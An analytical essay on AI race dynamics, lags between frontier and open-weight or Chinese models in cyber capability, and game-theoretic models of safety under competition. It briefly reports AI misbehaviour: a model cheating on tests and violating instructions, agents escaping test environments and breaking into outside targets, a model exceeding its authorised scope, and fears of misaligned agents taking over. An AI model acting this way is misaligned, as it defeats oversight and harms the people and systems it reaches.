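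Finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it. In the July tests by UK AISI / CAISI, Kimi K3 produced no complete exploits. In the simulated network attack, it averaged only one step more than Opus 4.6 and five fewer than the first version of Mythos Preview. By then, four closed models on public sale had finished the network attack, so the leading companies had caught up with the April result but the open-weight developers had not.

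The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. This is plausible because training a model on Claude's answers teaches it little about writing exploits if the public versions of Claude refuse to write them. Zhipu reportedly gave up trying to extract those skills from Fable.

GLM-5.3 was the next candidate. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) ranks it as the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, but it probably only matches the best closed models from before Mythos Preview. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular saw it succeed at some multistage attacks, but also violate its instructions in separate tests.

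Two tests in November made the gap look smaller:

- A Security, an Israeli company, built web applications with 14 planted flaws each, and gave every model the same 100 leads to investigate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, matching or beating the models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The difference between 93% and 86% is one flaw in 14. The company didn't test any Anthropic model.
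- Vals, a testing company, ran models through attacks on simulated corporate networks. In The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, compared with 81% for Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to trusted partners. An attack cost $2–3 with DeepSeek and $17–46 with GPT-6-Sol.

The A Security test is too easy to show whether the Chinese models have reached Mythos Preview's level, since several models found nearly all the flaws. The Vals result is stronger evidence, but the models in that test were following multistep instructions, and Mythos Preview stood out most for its ability to work out an attack on its own.

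By December, an open-weight model could match the best closed models at some hacking tasks, but there was no good evidence that any open-weight model had reached Mythos Preview's level overall. Kimi K3 also fell short of Mythos Preview in general capability.

Chinese developers may have more capable models than they release. Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it, that Tencent did the same with Hy4, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest Qwen model. China's commerce ministry had proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. If these companies are now withholding too, the lack of a public match is weaker evidence of what they can build, although it does mean that criminals don't have one yet.

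Most forecasts from the middle of the year were a little too short or have not yet come due. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior official at UK AISI, said in June that open models might be only five to seven months behind and were likely to catch up with Mythos within months. That lag would have meant a match for Mythos Preview between early September and early November. UK AISI's measured range of 4–7 months would have meant a match between August and November, although the institute warned against using the range that way.

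scaling01's forecast for general capability has held up better, since it had Moonshot catching up only in late December and Chinese models as a group in March.

By the time an open-weight developer matches Mythos Preview, the leading models will be well ahead of it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes a harder simulated network with stronger defences and no planted route in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the summer, never did.

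### What defenders did with the time

According to Anthropic, the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them serious. A few months' head start was useful to these companies, which employ engineers who can repair their code.

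Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that everyone else depends on, and the results there were much poorer. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but people first had to confirm that it was real and write a proper report. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

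Three months later the backlog was larger. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, went through the public ledger in which Anthropic records its findings:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's claimed total | 26,153 |
| Entered in the ledger | 2,736 |
| Reported to the maintainer, with no confirmed fix | 2,096 |
| Fixed | 202 |
| Withdrawn or duplicate | 247 |

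Anthropic's dashboard gave a higher figure of 421 patched flaws, and Garrity, who works for a security company, could not reconcile the two figures. Even 421 is less than a sixth of the number in the ledger. The flaws also seem to be less serious than Anthropic first suggested. Among those with ratings from both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

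Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, was harsher, objecting that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain. Anthropic has a fair reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since attackers could use them, but that doesn't explain why its totals disagree. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* also concludes that the new models sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair. Anthropic seems to accept the point, as its *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the company will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

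Some of the progress came from a model on public sale rather than a withheld one. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to Anthropic. They were fixing their own code, so they could skip most of the reporting.

The software industry normally allows 90 days between finding a flaw and publishing it. GPT-5.5 came out long before the first 90 days were over. By December, the wait for an open-weight equivalent had lasted more than 225 days, which was enough time for well-staffed companies to fix flaws, but clearly not for everyone.

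Attackers didn't wait for an equivalent either. Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, who said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. That same month, critical flaws came to light so quickly that people started calling it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) says the cyber risks of AI began to materialise then, but guesses that much of the activity was defenders bringing in more people to patch the internet. Publishing a flaw usually helps in the end, but attackers know where to look until everyone has installed the fix.

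### Which followers were already on the way

All the lags below run from the leader's announcement.

| Model withheld | What the leader revealed | First comparable model elsewhere | First comparable weights for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Method and smaller versions | Under 7 months (several groups) | 6.2 months (Gokaslan and Cohen) |
| GPT-3 | Method, and use through a service | 7 months (Gopher) | 23 months (OPT-175B, on application) |
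| Mythos Preview | Test results, then a related public model | 16 days (GPT-5.5) | None clearly after almost 8 months |

OpenAI revealed its methods twice, and its rivals still took months to match it each time. Anthropic revealed hardly anything about how it had made Mythos Preview, but OpenAI matched it with GPT-5.5 in just over two weeks. The secrecy didn't slow OpenAI because it was already building GPT-5.5 and didn't need Anthropic's help.

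DeepMind is the clearest example of a follower that started because of the leader's announcement. It had everything it needed to build Gopher except the conviction that it was worth doing. Meta depended on the leader even more, as did Gokaslan and Cohen, since each set out to copy a particular model from its published description. Chinese developers in 2026 fall between these cases. They were building large models anyway, but they also trained on the leaders' outputs, and they have been slowest to match the skills that the leaders' public models refuse to demonstrate.

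The cost of training explains much of the wait for public weights. GPT-2 cost $50,000 to copy, so two students could release a copy despite OpenAI's restriction. GPT-3 cost millions, so the public had to wait until a large company was willing to spend the money and share the result. Only a few companies could release weights for a model comparable to Mythos Preview, and a policy change by the Chinese government or Moonshot could delay that release more than any technical difficulty.

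Three cases are too few to separate these causes. Between 2019 and 2026, the cost of training, the number of capable rivals and the amount that leaders published all changed together, as did the tests for whether a rival had matched a model. Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had kept GPT-3 secret in 2020, so the estimate of the effect of its publicity remains a guess.

A larger problem is that both companies announced the models they withheld. Every rival learned from the announcements that the capability was possible and roughly how valuable it was, which was the most useful thing OpenAI could have revealed to DeepMind. A leader that said nothing might have kept its lead longer, but outsiders could not count a case they did not know about, and they did not know about Gopher for a year.

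## Does holding back only delay what others will build?

Rivals matched each withheld model within about seven months, and Mythos Preview within 16 days. This record supports the old argument that a developer who holds back changes only who builds a system, because others will soon build it anyway. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, collected versions of this argument from people who feared advanced AI but saw no point in trying to slow it.

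The argument is hardest to answer when it includes the downsides of abstaining. Appeals for caution mostly persuade careful developers, so if those developers stop, a less careful one will build the technology first. They also give up a lead they could have used for safety work. Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail* argues that every month of lead matters for safety, because rivals in a tight race would abandon caution for fear of each other. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives the example that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview before any American company did, the Chinese government would have had first access to it. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

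The argument needs three premises:

1. Another developer is able and willing to build the same system soon.
2. That developer will take about as long whether or not the leader holds back.
3. The delay is worth less than what the leader gives up.

### Is there a capable follower?

If one American company holds back, there are clearly others that could build the same thing. A domestic rival has usually matched the leader within about ten weeks, often with a model it was already building. If every American company held back, the only serious candidates would be Chinese. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could limit the pace of AI development on its own, claims that only one country can build a frontier model. It also points out that calls for a global agreement assume China would otherwise overtake the United States.

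Chinese developers expect to catch up with today's models soon. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that in June 2026 Elon Musk predicted a Chinese company would match Claude Fable in early 2027, and Tang Jie of Z.ai replied that it "won't take that long". ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* describes what seems to be the same exchange, but with Mythos as the model to match, and cites a forecast of February 2027 from the American think tank IAPS.

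Those predictions came before the November limits on rented chips. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that China rents nearly a quarter of its AI compute abroad and gets another fifth from smuggled chips. Losing all of that, about 45% of its compute, would immediately set China back a little under three months, if effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year. Slower growth afterwards would do more damage, mostly to DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. They have built many of China's best models, but they make no profit and have to keep releasing new models to raise money. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance reportedly have large stocks of Nvidia chips, though Tencent's president has said its model training will slow down too.

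China therefore has capable followers, but they may soon need longer than they did in 2025 and early 2026.

A developer that can build a system may still decide not to. Grace lists valuable technologies that many countries have held back over safety or ethics, such as nuclear power, human cloning and the genetic modification of people. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Other inventions sat unused. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, and nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

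These examples are good evidence that no technology is inevitable, but weaker evidence about AI in 2026, because few of them involved a rival that had already spent billions and come within half a year of the leader. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also rejects inevitability, because regulation changes which uses of a technology are profitable. This argument supports laws that bind every company, but it doesn't support one company holding back while its rivals carry on.

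In 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, China's government delayed its own companies' releases by three to six months while it wrote rules for generative AI, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk. Most of the testing since then has concerned political content, so it isn't clear that the government would accept a similar delay over the risk of losing control of AI.

### What followers lose from each kind of restraint

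The leader's models help followers by giving them outputs to train on, showing them that a capability is possible, and creating commercial pressure to match it. The leader can withhold some of this help while still providing the rest.

| What the leader does | Outputs to learn from | Proof that it can be done | Commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't train the model | None | None | None |
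| Trains it and says nothing | None, barring theft | None, barring leaks | Little |
| Trains it and announces it, but doesn't release it | None, barring theft | Some | Some |
| Releases it to a few users | Few | Strong | Considerable |
| Sells it to everyone | Many | Strong | Strong |

If the leader doesn't train the model, followers get no help from it, but the leader can't use it either, even for safety research. A rival already training a similar model loses very little.

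In September 2026, Musk suggested the middle course. He thought research was unlikely to slow but said companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Followers then have no outputs to copy, while the leader can use the model to speed up its own research, so the real gap between them may grow. But keeping a model in-house doesn't prevent accidents there. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists several from summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face and other targets.

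Followers may lose little when a company withholds only its newest version, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October 2026, but Reuters reported that it shelved the release in September because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. GPT-6 Astra, which GPT-6.1 was meant to improve on, stayed in use, so followers could keep learning from it and missed only what the update added. OpenAI also continued the line, since the British institute published test results for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December.

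When Anthropic gave only limited access to Mythos Preview, it kept most of the model's outputs from rivals, but they still learned that such a model could be built and had a target to aim for. Once Fable 5 was on sale, the main outputs rivals still lacked were examples of hacking.

### How much would China slow if America did?

In December 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that China was 6–7 months behind the United States in AI, and would be 13–14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow American ones. It calls this following "drafting", after cyclists who ride close behind a leader to save energy. The difference of about seven months is slightly more than the Institute for Progress attributes to distillation alone.

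ChinaTalk then considers two ways in which the United States might slow down:

- **The government limits what companies can use.** It might cap the compute they spend on development, or restrict their use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to cost a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it.
- **Companies keep building but wait longer before release.** ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay the same or even widen, because Chinese companies would have only older models to learn from. It doesn't count this as pacing, since capabilities inside the companies would grow as fast as before.

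The second scenario would make published lags very misleading. ChinaTalk adds two months for holding times, so a public gap of seven months means an internal gap of nine. If American companies held every model for six months longer and Chinese companies kept up their speed, Chinese public models would be only one month behind American ones. Newspapers would report that China had nearly caught up, but the internal gap would still be nine months. If the lack of new American models instead set Chinese companies back by the full six months, the public gap would stay at seven months and the internal gap would grow to 15.

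ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate on its own, perhaps without an agreement with China. That conclusion depends partly on the estimate that following saves Chinese companies seven months, which is at the top of the plausible range. If following saves only three or four months, they have less to lose from an American slowdown. They may also find ways to copy a model that reveals less of its reasoning. ChinaTalk cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved dramatically after training on the reconstructions.

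### A six-month halt, worked through

Suppose a leader is seven months ahead and makes no progress for six months. If the follower keeps its speed, it gains six months and the lead shrinks to one month. If the follower slows to half speed, it gains only three months and the lead shrinks to four.

Assuming that the follower drops to half speed on the first day of the halt is unrealistic, because the leader's released models remain available. The follower starts seven months behind those models, so it has better models to learn from throughout the halt. Its progress would slow late, when it had nearly caught up and had little left to learn from them.

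| Follower's speed | Lead left after six months | Time until the follower catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed throughout | 1.0 month | 7.0 months |
| Falls steadily from full to half as the gap closes | 2.1 months | 9.7 months |
| Full for three months, then half | 2.5 months | 11.0 months |
| Half speed throughout | 4.0 months | 14.0 months |

To slow the follower sooner, the leader would have to make it harder to learn from models already on sale, as Anthropic and OpenAI tried to do in October. ChinaTalk's figures give a rough idea of how much that could matter. If Chinese companies on their own would be 13.5 months behind, then after a six-month halt they would be 7.5 months behind the point where the leader stopped, which is slightly further behind than they are now. Taken literally, this means they would make no progress without help. That is surely too pessimistic, because they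 would keep the models, data and methods they had already gained.

Some of the lost lead might also return after the halt. The leader would still have more chips, and the follower would again be copying a leader that keeps improving. If compute and copying set the normal gap, the gap should drift back towards seven months, unless the follower used the halt to get more chips or find better methods.

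### How far can democracies slow down?

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it for safety research. He would let companies keep training models, but wants them to take enough time to make the models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it. In a passage Qian quotes, he says democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian countries, above all China. If they slow by more, he argues, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead.

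Amodei wants a year or two, but his current lead is seven months in public and perhaps nine internally, so he wants to lengthen it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he supports, including limits on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, stronger protection against theft, and action against distillation. Anthropic hopes these measures will secure a lead of 12–24 months, which would be just enough to cover the time he wants.

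The limit also depends on how fast the follower moves. Let s be the leader's speed and v the follower's, each as a share of its normal speed, over a period of T months:

delay gained = (1 − s) × T

lead lost = (v − s) × T

If the follower doesn't slow at all, v is 1 and the lead shrinks by as much as the frontier is delayed, which is Amodei's limit. But suppose American companies run at half speed for two years, and Chinese companies drop to three-quarters speed because they have less to copy. The frontier then advances 12 months less than it would have, while the lead shrinks by only six months. Nobody has measured v, so this example only shows what could happen.

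Parrack has a different objection to the limit, arguing that the main American advantage is compute, not a few months of research. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times China's AI compute, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. At equal capability, that might make the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast. It could then match its rival's research speed with under a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety and security. With twice the rival's compute, its research would still be about 1.4 times as fast, if speed rises with compute at the rate those figures imply.

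Parrack would therefore cap the compute that companies spend on research but let them keep selling AI. If China put half its compute into research and one American company matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left for running AI as China (8.5 units against 0.5). If three American companies each matched it, the United States would have 15 times as much.

This reasoning answers the fear that a short slowdown would be permanent well. It is less convincing about the slowdown itself, because a follower can advance faster by copying than through its own research alone. Parrack accepts that theft could eliminate the American lead, and wants companies to use the time to improve their security.

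China could also pool its compute while American companies remained separate. In an AI Futures Project scenario where China does this through a single national project, the leading American company has at most twice China's compute, which is too small a lead for the generous cap that Parrack has in mind.

Qian complains that nobody says how large a lead is enough. People in Washington told Qian that the United States needed to be further ahead before it could comfortably slow down, but none had a clear answer when asked how far. Without a number, any lead can seem too short. One could estimate the lead needed, though. If American companies ran at half speed and v was between 0.75 and 1, a year's delay would shorten the lead by six to 12 months. A government that wanted three months left over would need to start with a lead of nine to 15 months.

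### One company, one country or both

If only one leading American company holds back, its American rivals carry on, and Chinese companies can learn from those rivals' models. If all the leading American companies hold back, Chinese developers have no newer models to copy, so they take longer to produce an equivalent, which may also improve more slowly.

Amodei hopes that one company's restraint will spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes telling recruits who choose Anthropic for a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in that practice. This can work for measures that require little sacrifice. After Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do so too. Giving up a model is a much larger sacrifice, and no company has promised to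 match a rival that does it. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

An agreement among all the companies would need the government's help, because competition law makes some forms of coordination difficult. But rules needn't be expensive. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would cost perhaps 1–2%, compared with America's tenfold advantage in compute. If that means 2% less effective compute, it would delay progress by about three days at 15-fold growth a year. A full pause would cause a much longer delay, but most people who want one want China to pause as well.

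Whether China would do so depends partly on what it expects America to do. Grace illustrates this with a game between two players who each have ten units of wealth. Building AI costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that destroys both players' wealth. These are one player's average gains and losses:

| | The other holds back | The other builds |
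|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Building alone has an even chance of gaining 9 units or losing 11, so on average it loses one. With these payoffs, each player does best by copying the other whenever the risk of disaster is between 45% and 90%. Below 45%, each should build whatever the other does, and above 90%, neither should build. The payoffs are invented, and in reality the two sides may disagree about the risk. But the game shows that a follower who would build if the leader builds might not build if the leader stops.

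So far neither government wants to stop. President Trump opposes a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). The state-run China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit" (Trivium China Podcast, *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*). Kendra Schaefer, the podcast's guest, thinks Beijing takes the risks seriously but rejects the idea that China's progress is the problem. She thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's approach to releasing open weights.

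### What is a few months' delay worth?

Grace suspects that people treat a delay that can't last forever as if it were no delay at all. Many people who make the replaceability argument also say that a few months of lead are precious, and the two claims are in tension. They can reply that a lead, unlike a delay, benefits one side in particular. But if the point of a lead is safety, the leader has to slow down at some stage, because a company that always runs at full speed to protect its lead gets no extra time for safety.

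The value of a pause also depends on when it happens. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak to act on their own or deceive anyone, and researchers had nothing realistic to study. In 2026 they have realistic examples. That could be a reason to save the lead for even more capable models, but a developer that does so may wait too long. Amodei fears that within 6–12 months a group of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet.

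The leader may also give up less by holding back than it appears to. Parrack argues that a steadier pace might not delay the leader, since failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled Astra release set OpenAI back by weeks to months. ChinaTalk adds that sales lost by American companies wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese ones.

A delay helps most if the follower benefits from the work done during it. In one of Grace's models, unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival devotes everything to speed, and half of the leader's safety work also makes the rival's AI safer. The leader does best by devoting everything to safety, even though this cuts its chance of finishing first from 50% to zero, because the rival then gets halfway to full safety without doing any safety work itself.

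Grace warns that the model is crude and that other plausible numbers favour going faster. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival uses half of the leader's safety work. If the rival ignored that work, the leader would give up first place without making the winning system any safer.

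## How does it matter who the follower is?

In Grace's last example, the outcome depended on how the rival used the leader's safety work. It also matters what the rival would do to win. The leader is free to be careful if the follower doesn't mind coming second, but a follower that dreads losing may take almost any risk to get ahead. Researchers have modeled this problem mathematically, and one of the oldest models is simple enough to work through by hand.

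### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

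A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards the rival. If e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e = 1, it considers the rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The follower has two options:

- It can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) on average.
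- It can undercut the leader. To finish first, it has to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ, so this is worth almost s − Δ.

Undercutting pays if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The most safety the leader can afford is therefore:

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose the lead is 0.2. If e = 1, the leader can set its safety no higher than 0.2 without giving the follower a reason to undercut it, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e = 0.4, the leader can raise its safety to 0.5, because the follower then gets 0.3 whether it yields (0.5 × 0.6) or undercuts (0.5 − 0.2). If e is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

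Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula without the algebra. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derive it again as a special case of a broader model and add the follower's own choice of safety. That choice is (1 − e)Δ/e when the leader can't choose complete safety without risking being overtaken. In the example with e = 0.4, the follower's safety is 0.3, which is 0.2 below the leader's. The follower never builds anything, but the threat of being overtaken stops the leader from being more careful.

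Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams are equally hostile, but the inequality uses only the follower's payoffs. The limit on the leader therefore depends on how much the follower dreads the leader's victory, and the leader's own hostility toward the follower doesn't affect it.

A follower's fear of disaster helps as much as goodwill would. If a follower values winning at 1, losing at 0 and a disaster at −C, its enmity on the scale above is 1/(1 + C). Enmity is 1 when C is 0 but falls to 0.2 when C is 4, and a lead of 0.2 is then enough for complete safety.

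Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, where a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival win. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the Cold War to argue that competitors may risk extinction to avoid defeat. Within the model, an enmity above 1 is no worse than e = 1, because the follower can't take fewer than zero precautions. A leader with a lead of 0.2 can therefore always choose a safety of 0.2 without falling behind. In reality, a follower that desperate could also try sabotage or war.

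### What happens with more rivals or more information

To study larger races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is large, cutting corners gives a team little advantage compared with being good at building AI. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
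|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every column, except at higher values of μ when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help. A team that knows it is in a close race has a strong reason to cut corners.

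Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that states which know nothing are at least as safe as states which know only their own capability. But whether it is safer for them to know each other's capabilities as well depends on how much luck decides the race. In the original model, the team with the highest c − s always wins. In theirs, it only has better odds:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × advantage in c − s))

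Here m is the decisiveness of the race. An advantage of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m = 1, 73% if m = 5 and 98% if m = 20. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety greatly improves the odds of winning.

If states know each other's capabilities, they may learn that they are far apart and stop competing, or that they are close and become reckless. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, the race is safer when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, as long as m, which measures how decisive the research is, stays below about 6. Above that, the race is more dangerous when capabilities are public. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that early research is usually less decisive, because nobody yet knows what will work.

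Knowing that they are behind has led some countries to race, but not others. The United States gave its satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and launched its own satellite four months later. Argentina and Brazil know how far they are behind the nuclear powers but have not raced to build a bomb.

### Why a follower that catches up can become less dangerous

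Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a longer lead can make the race more dangerous, which never happens in the Δ/e formula. In their model, states choose whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivalry is moderate or the follower is weak, the follower doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But if the rivalry is intense and the follower is fairly close, it will use the risky technology while still behind, and the shared danger falls if it catches up.

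The most dangerous follower is one that can win only by cutting corners. A follower that is far behind would probably lose even if it cut corners, and one that has drawn level can win without doing so. A leader that slightly extends its lead over a close and hostile rival could therefore increase the danger.

Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race game in pairs. A safe move took a player one step forward and an unsafe move one and a half, but unsafe moves also raised the player's risk of a setback at the end. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, players took about as many risks when the setback could be 90% likely as when it could be 60% likely.

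Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose an unsafe move after their opponent had made one, with the odds nearly doubling in the fullest analyses. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other), which is weak support for the paper's title. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment didn't test whether people would endanger others to avoid losing.

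### When a leader would pause while a follower keeps going

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down voluntarily. Each company can change its speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the most capable AI gets ahead of the safety research, a disaster could end both companies' profits.

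In the cooperative outcome, the follower always goes at full speed until it catches up. The leader goes at full speed until it is a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until either the safety research or the follower catches up. The leader can let the follower catch up because the danger depends only on the most capable AI, so the follower adds none until it reaches the frontier.

Two companies that are level with each other, and with the safety research, gain more by pacing together than by racing together if:

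yearly risk of disaster ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of full development speed, and α − β is how fast each company's profits would grow if both raced. (If the risk varies, Fudenberg and Koh use an equivalent constant risk.) If profits would grow by 10% a year and safety research advances at half of full speed, companies that count only their own profits would rather race unless the yearly risk of disaster is at least 5%. They would race at a 4% yearly risk, even though that would be appalling for everyone else.

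At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing are stable, so each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Pacing is harder to maintain if companies can hide their newest models, because a company that breaks the arrangement can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

A government that is behind may race even if the leading government pauses. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause, and if neither does, both race. But if one state is ahead, it may pause because it is likely to win anyway, while the follower races for a small chance to overtake it. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life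 Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

### What the models leave out

None of these models includes copying, which is probably their most important omission for AI. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower can go at full speed whether or not the leader pauses. Chinese developers seem to get several months of their progress from following American ones, so a pause by the leader might slow them too. The models may therefore overestimate how quickly a real follower would overtake a cautious leader.

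Δ also can't be converted into months, because nobody knows whether a six-month lead is 0.05 or 0.5 on Armstrong and colleagues' scale. Nobody has measured e for any company or government either. The formula shows which changes help, but not how many weeks of testing a leader has time for.

Most of the models describe a race between two players with a finish line. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that it assumes two equal competitors, while the real race may also involve companies and smaller states. Anthropic, which wants America to stay well ahead, warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a point at which one side has won for good.

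Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner's precautions matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption, because a losing competitor may also run dangerous tests. If the winner and the loser contribute equally to the risk and enmity is 0.9, each state that doesn't know its own position takes 45% fewer precautions than if only the winner's precautions mattered. It bears the full burden of its own precautions, but the benefit depends partly on how careful its rival is.

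Finally, safety in these theoretical models depends mostly on whether developers are willing to pursue it. In practice, researchers also have to discover how to make AI systems safe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that in a race, they have less time to study the systems at each level of capability before more capable ones arrive.

### How four kinds of follower compare

| | Domestic rival | Foreign company | Open-weight developer | Secret state programme |
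|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | About 10 weeks (ECI, first company to match the leader, 2024 to mid-2026) | About 5 months (ECI, Kimi K3 and American models, July 2026) | 4 months on average (ECI, open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026) | Unknown |
| Hostility | Mostly commercial | Commercial, but its government may be hostile | Depends on who downloads the model | Probably high |
| Caution | The leader's law applies | Another country's law applies | Users can remove the safeguards | Unknown |
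| Visibility | Public models only, unless evaluators have inside access | Public models only | Anyone can test the released model | Very low |
| Binding agreement | Possible through the law | Needs both governments, or terms that suit both sides | Possible only before release | Hard to verify |

One company can be in more than one column. Moonshot, for example, is a foreign company and an open-weight developer.

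**A domestic rival** is the closest follower, which makes it the most dangerous by the Δ/e formula. But its enmity is probably lower than a hostile government's. If Anthropic built a safe and very powerful AI first, OpenAI's shareholders would lose a lot of money, but they would still live in the country that had it.

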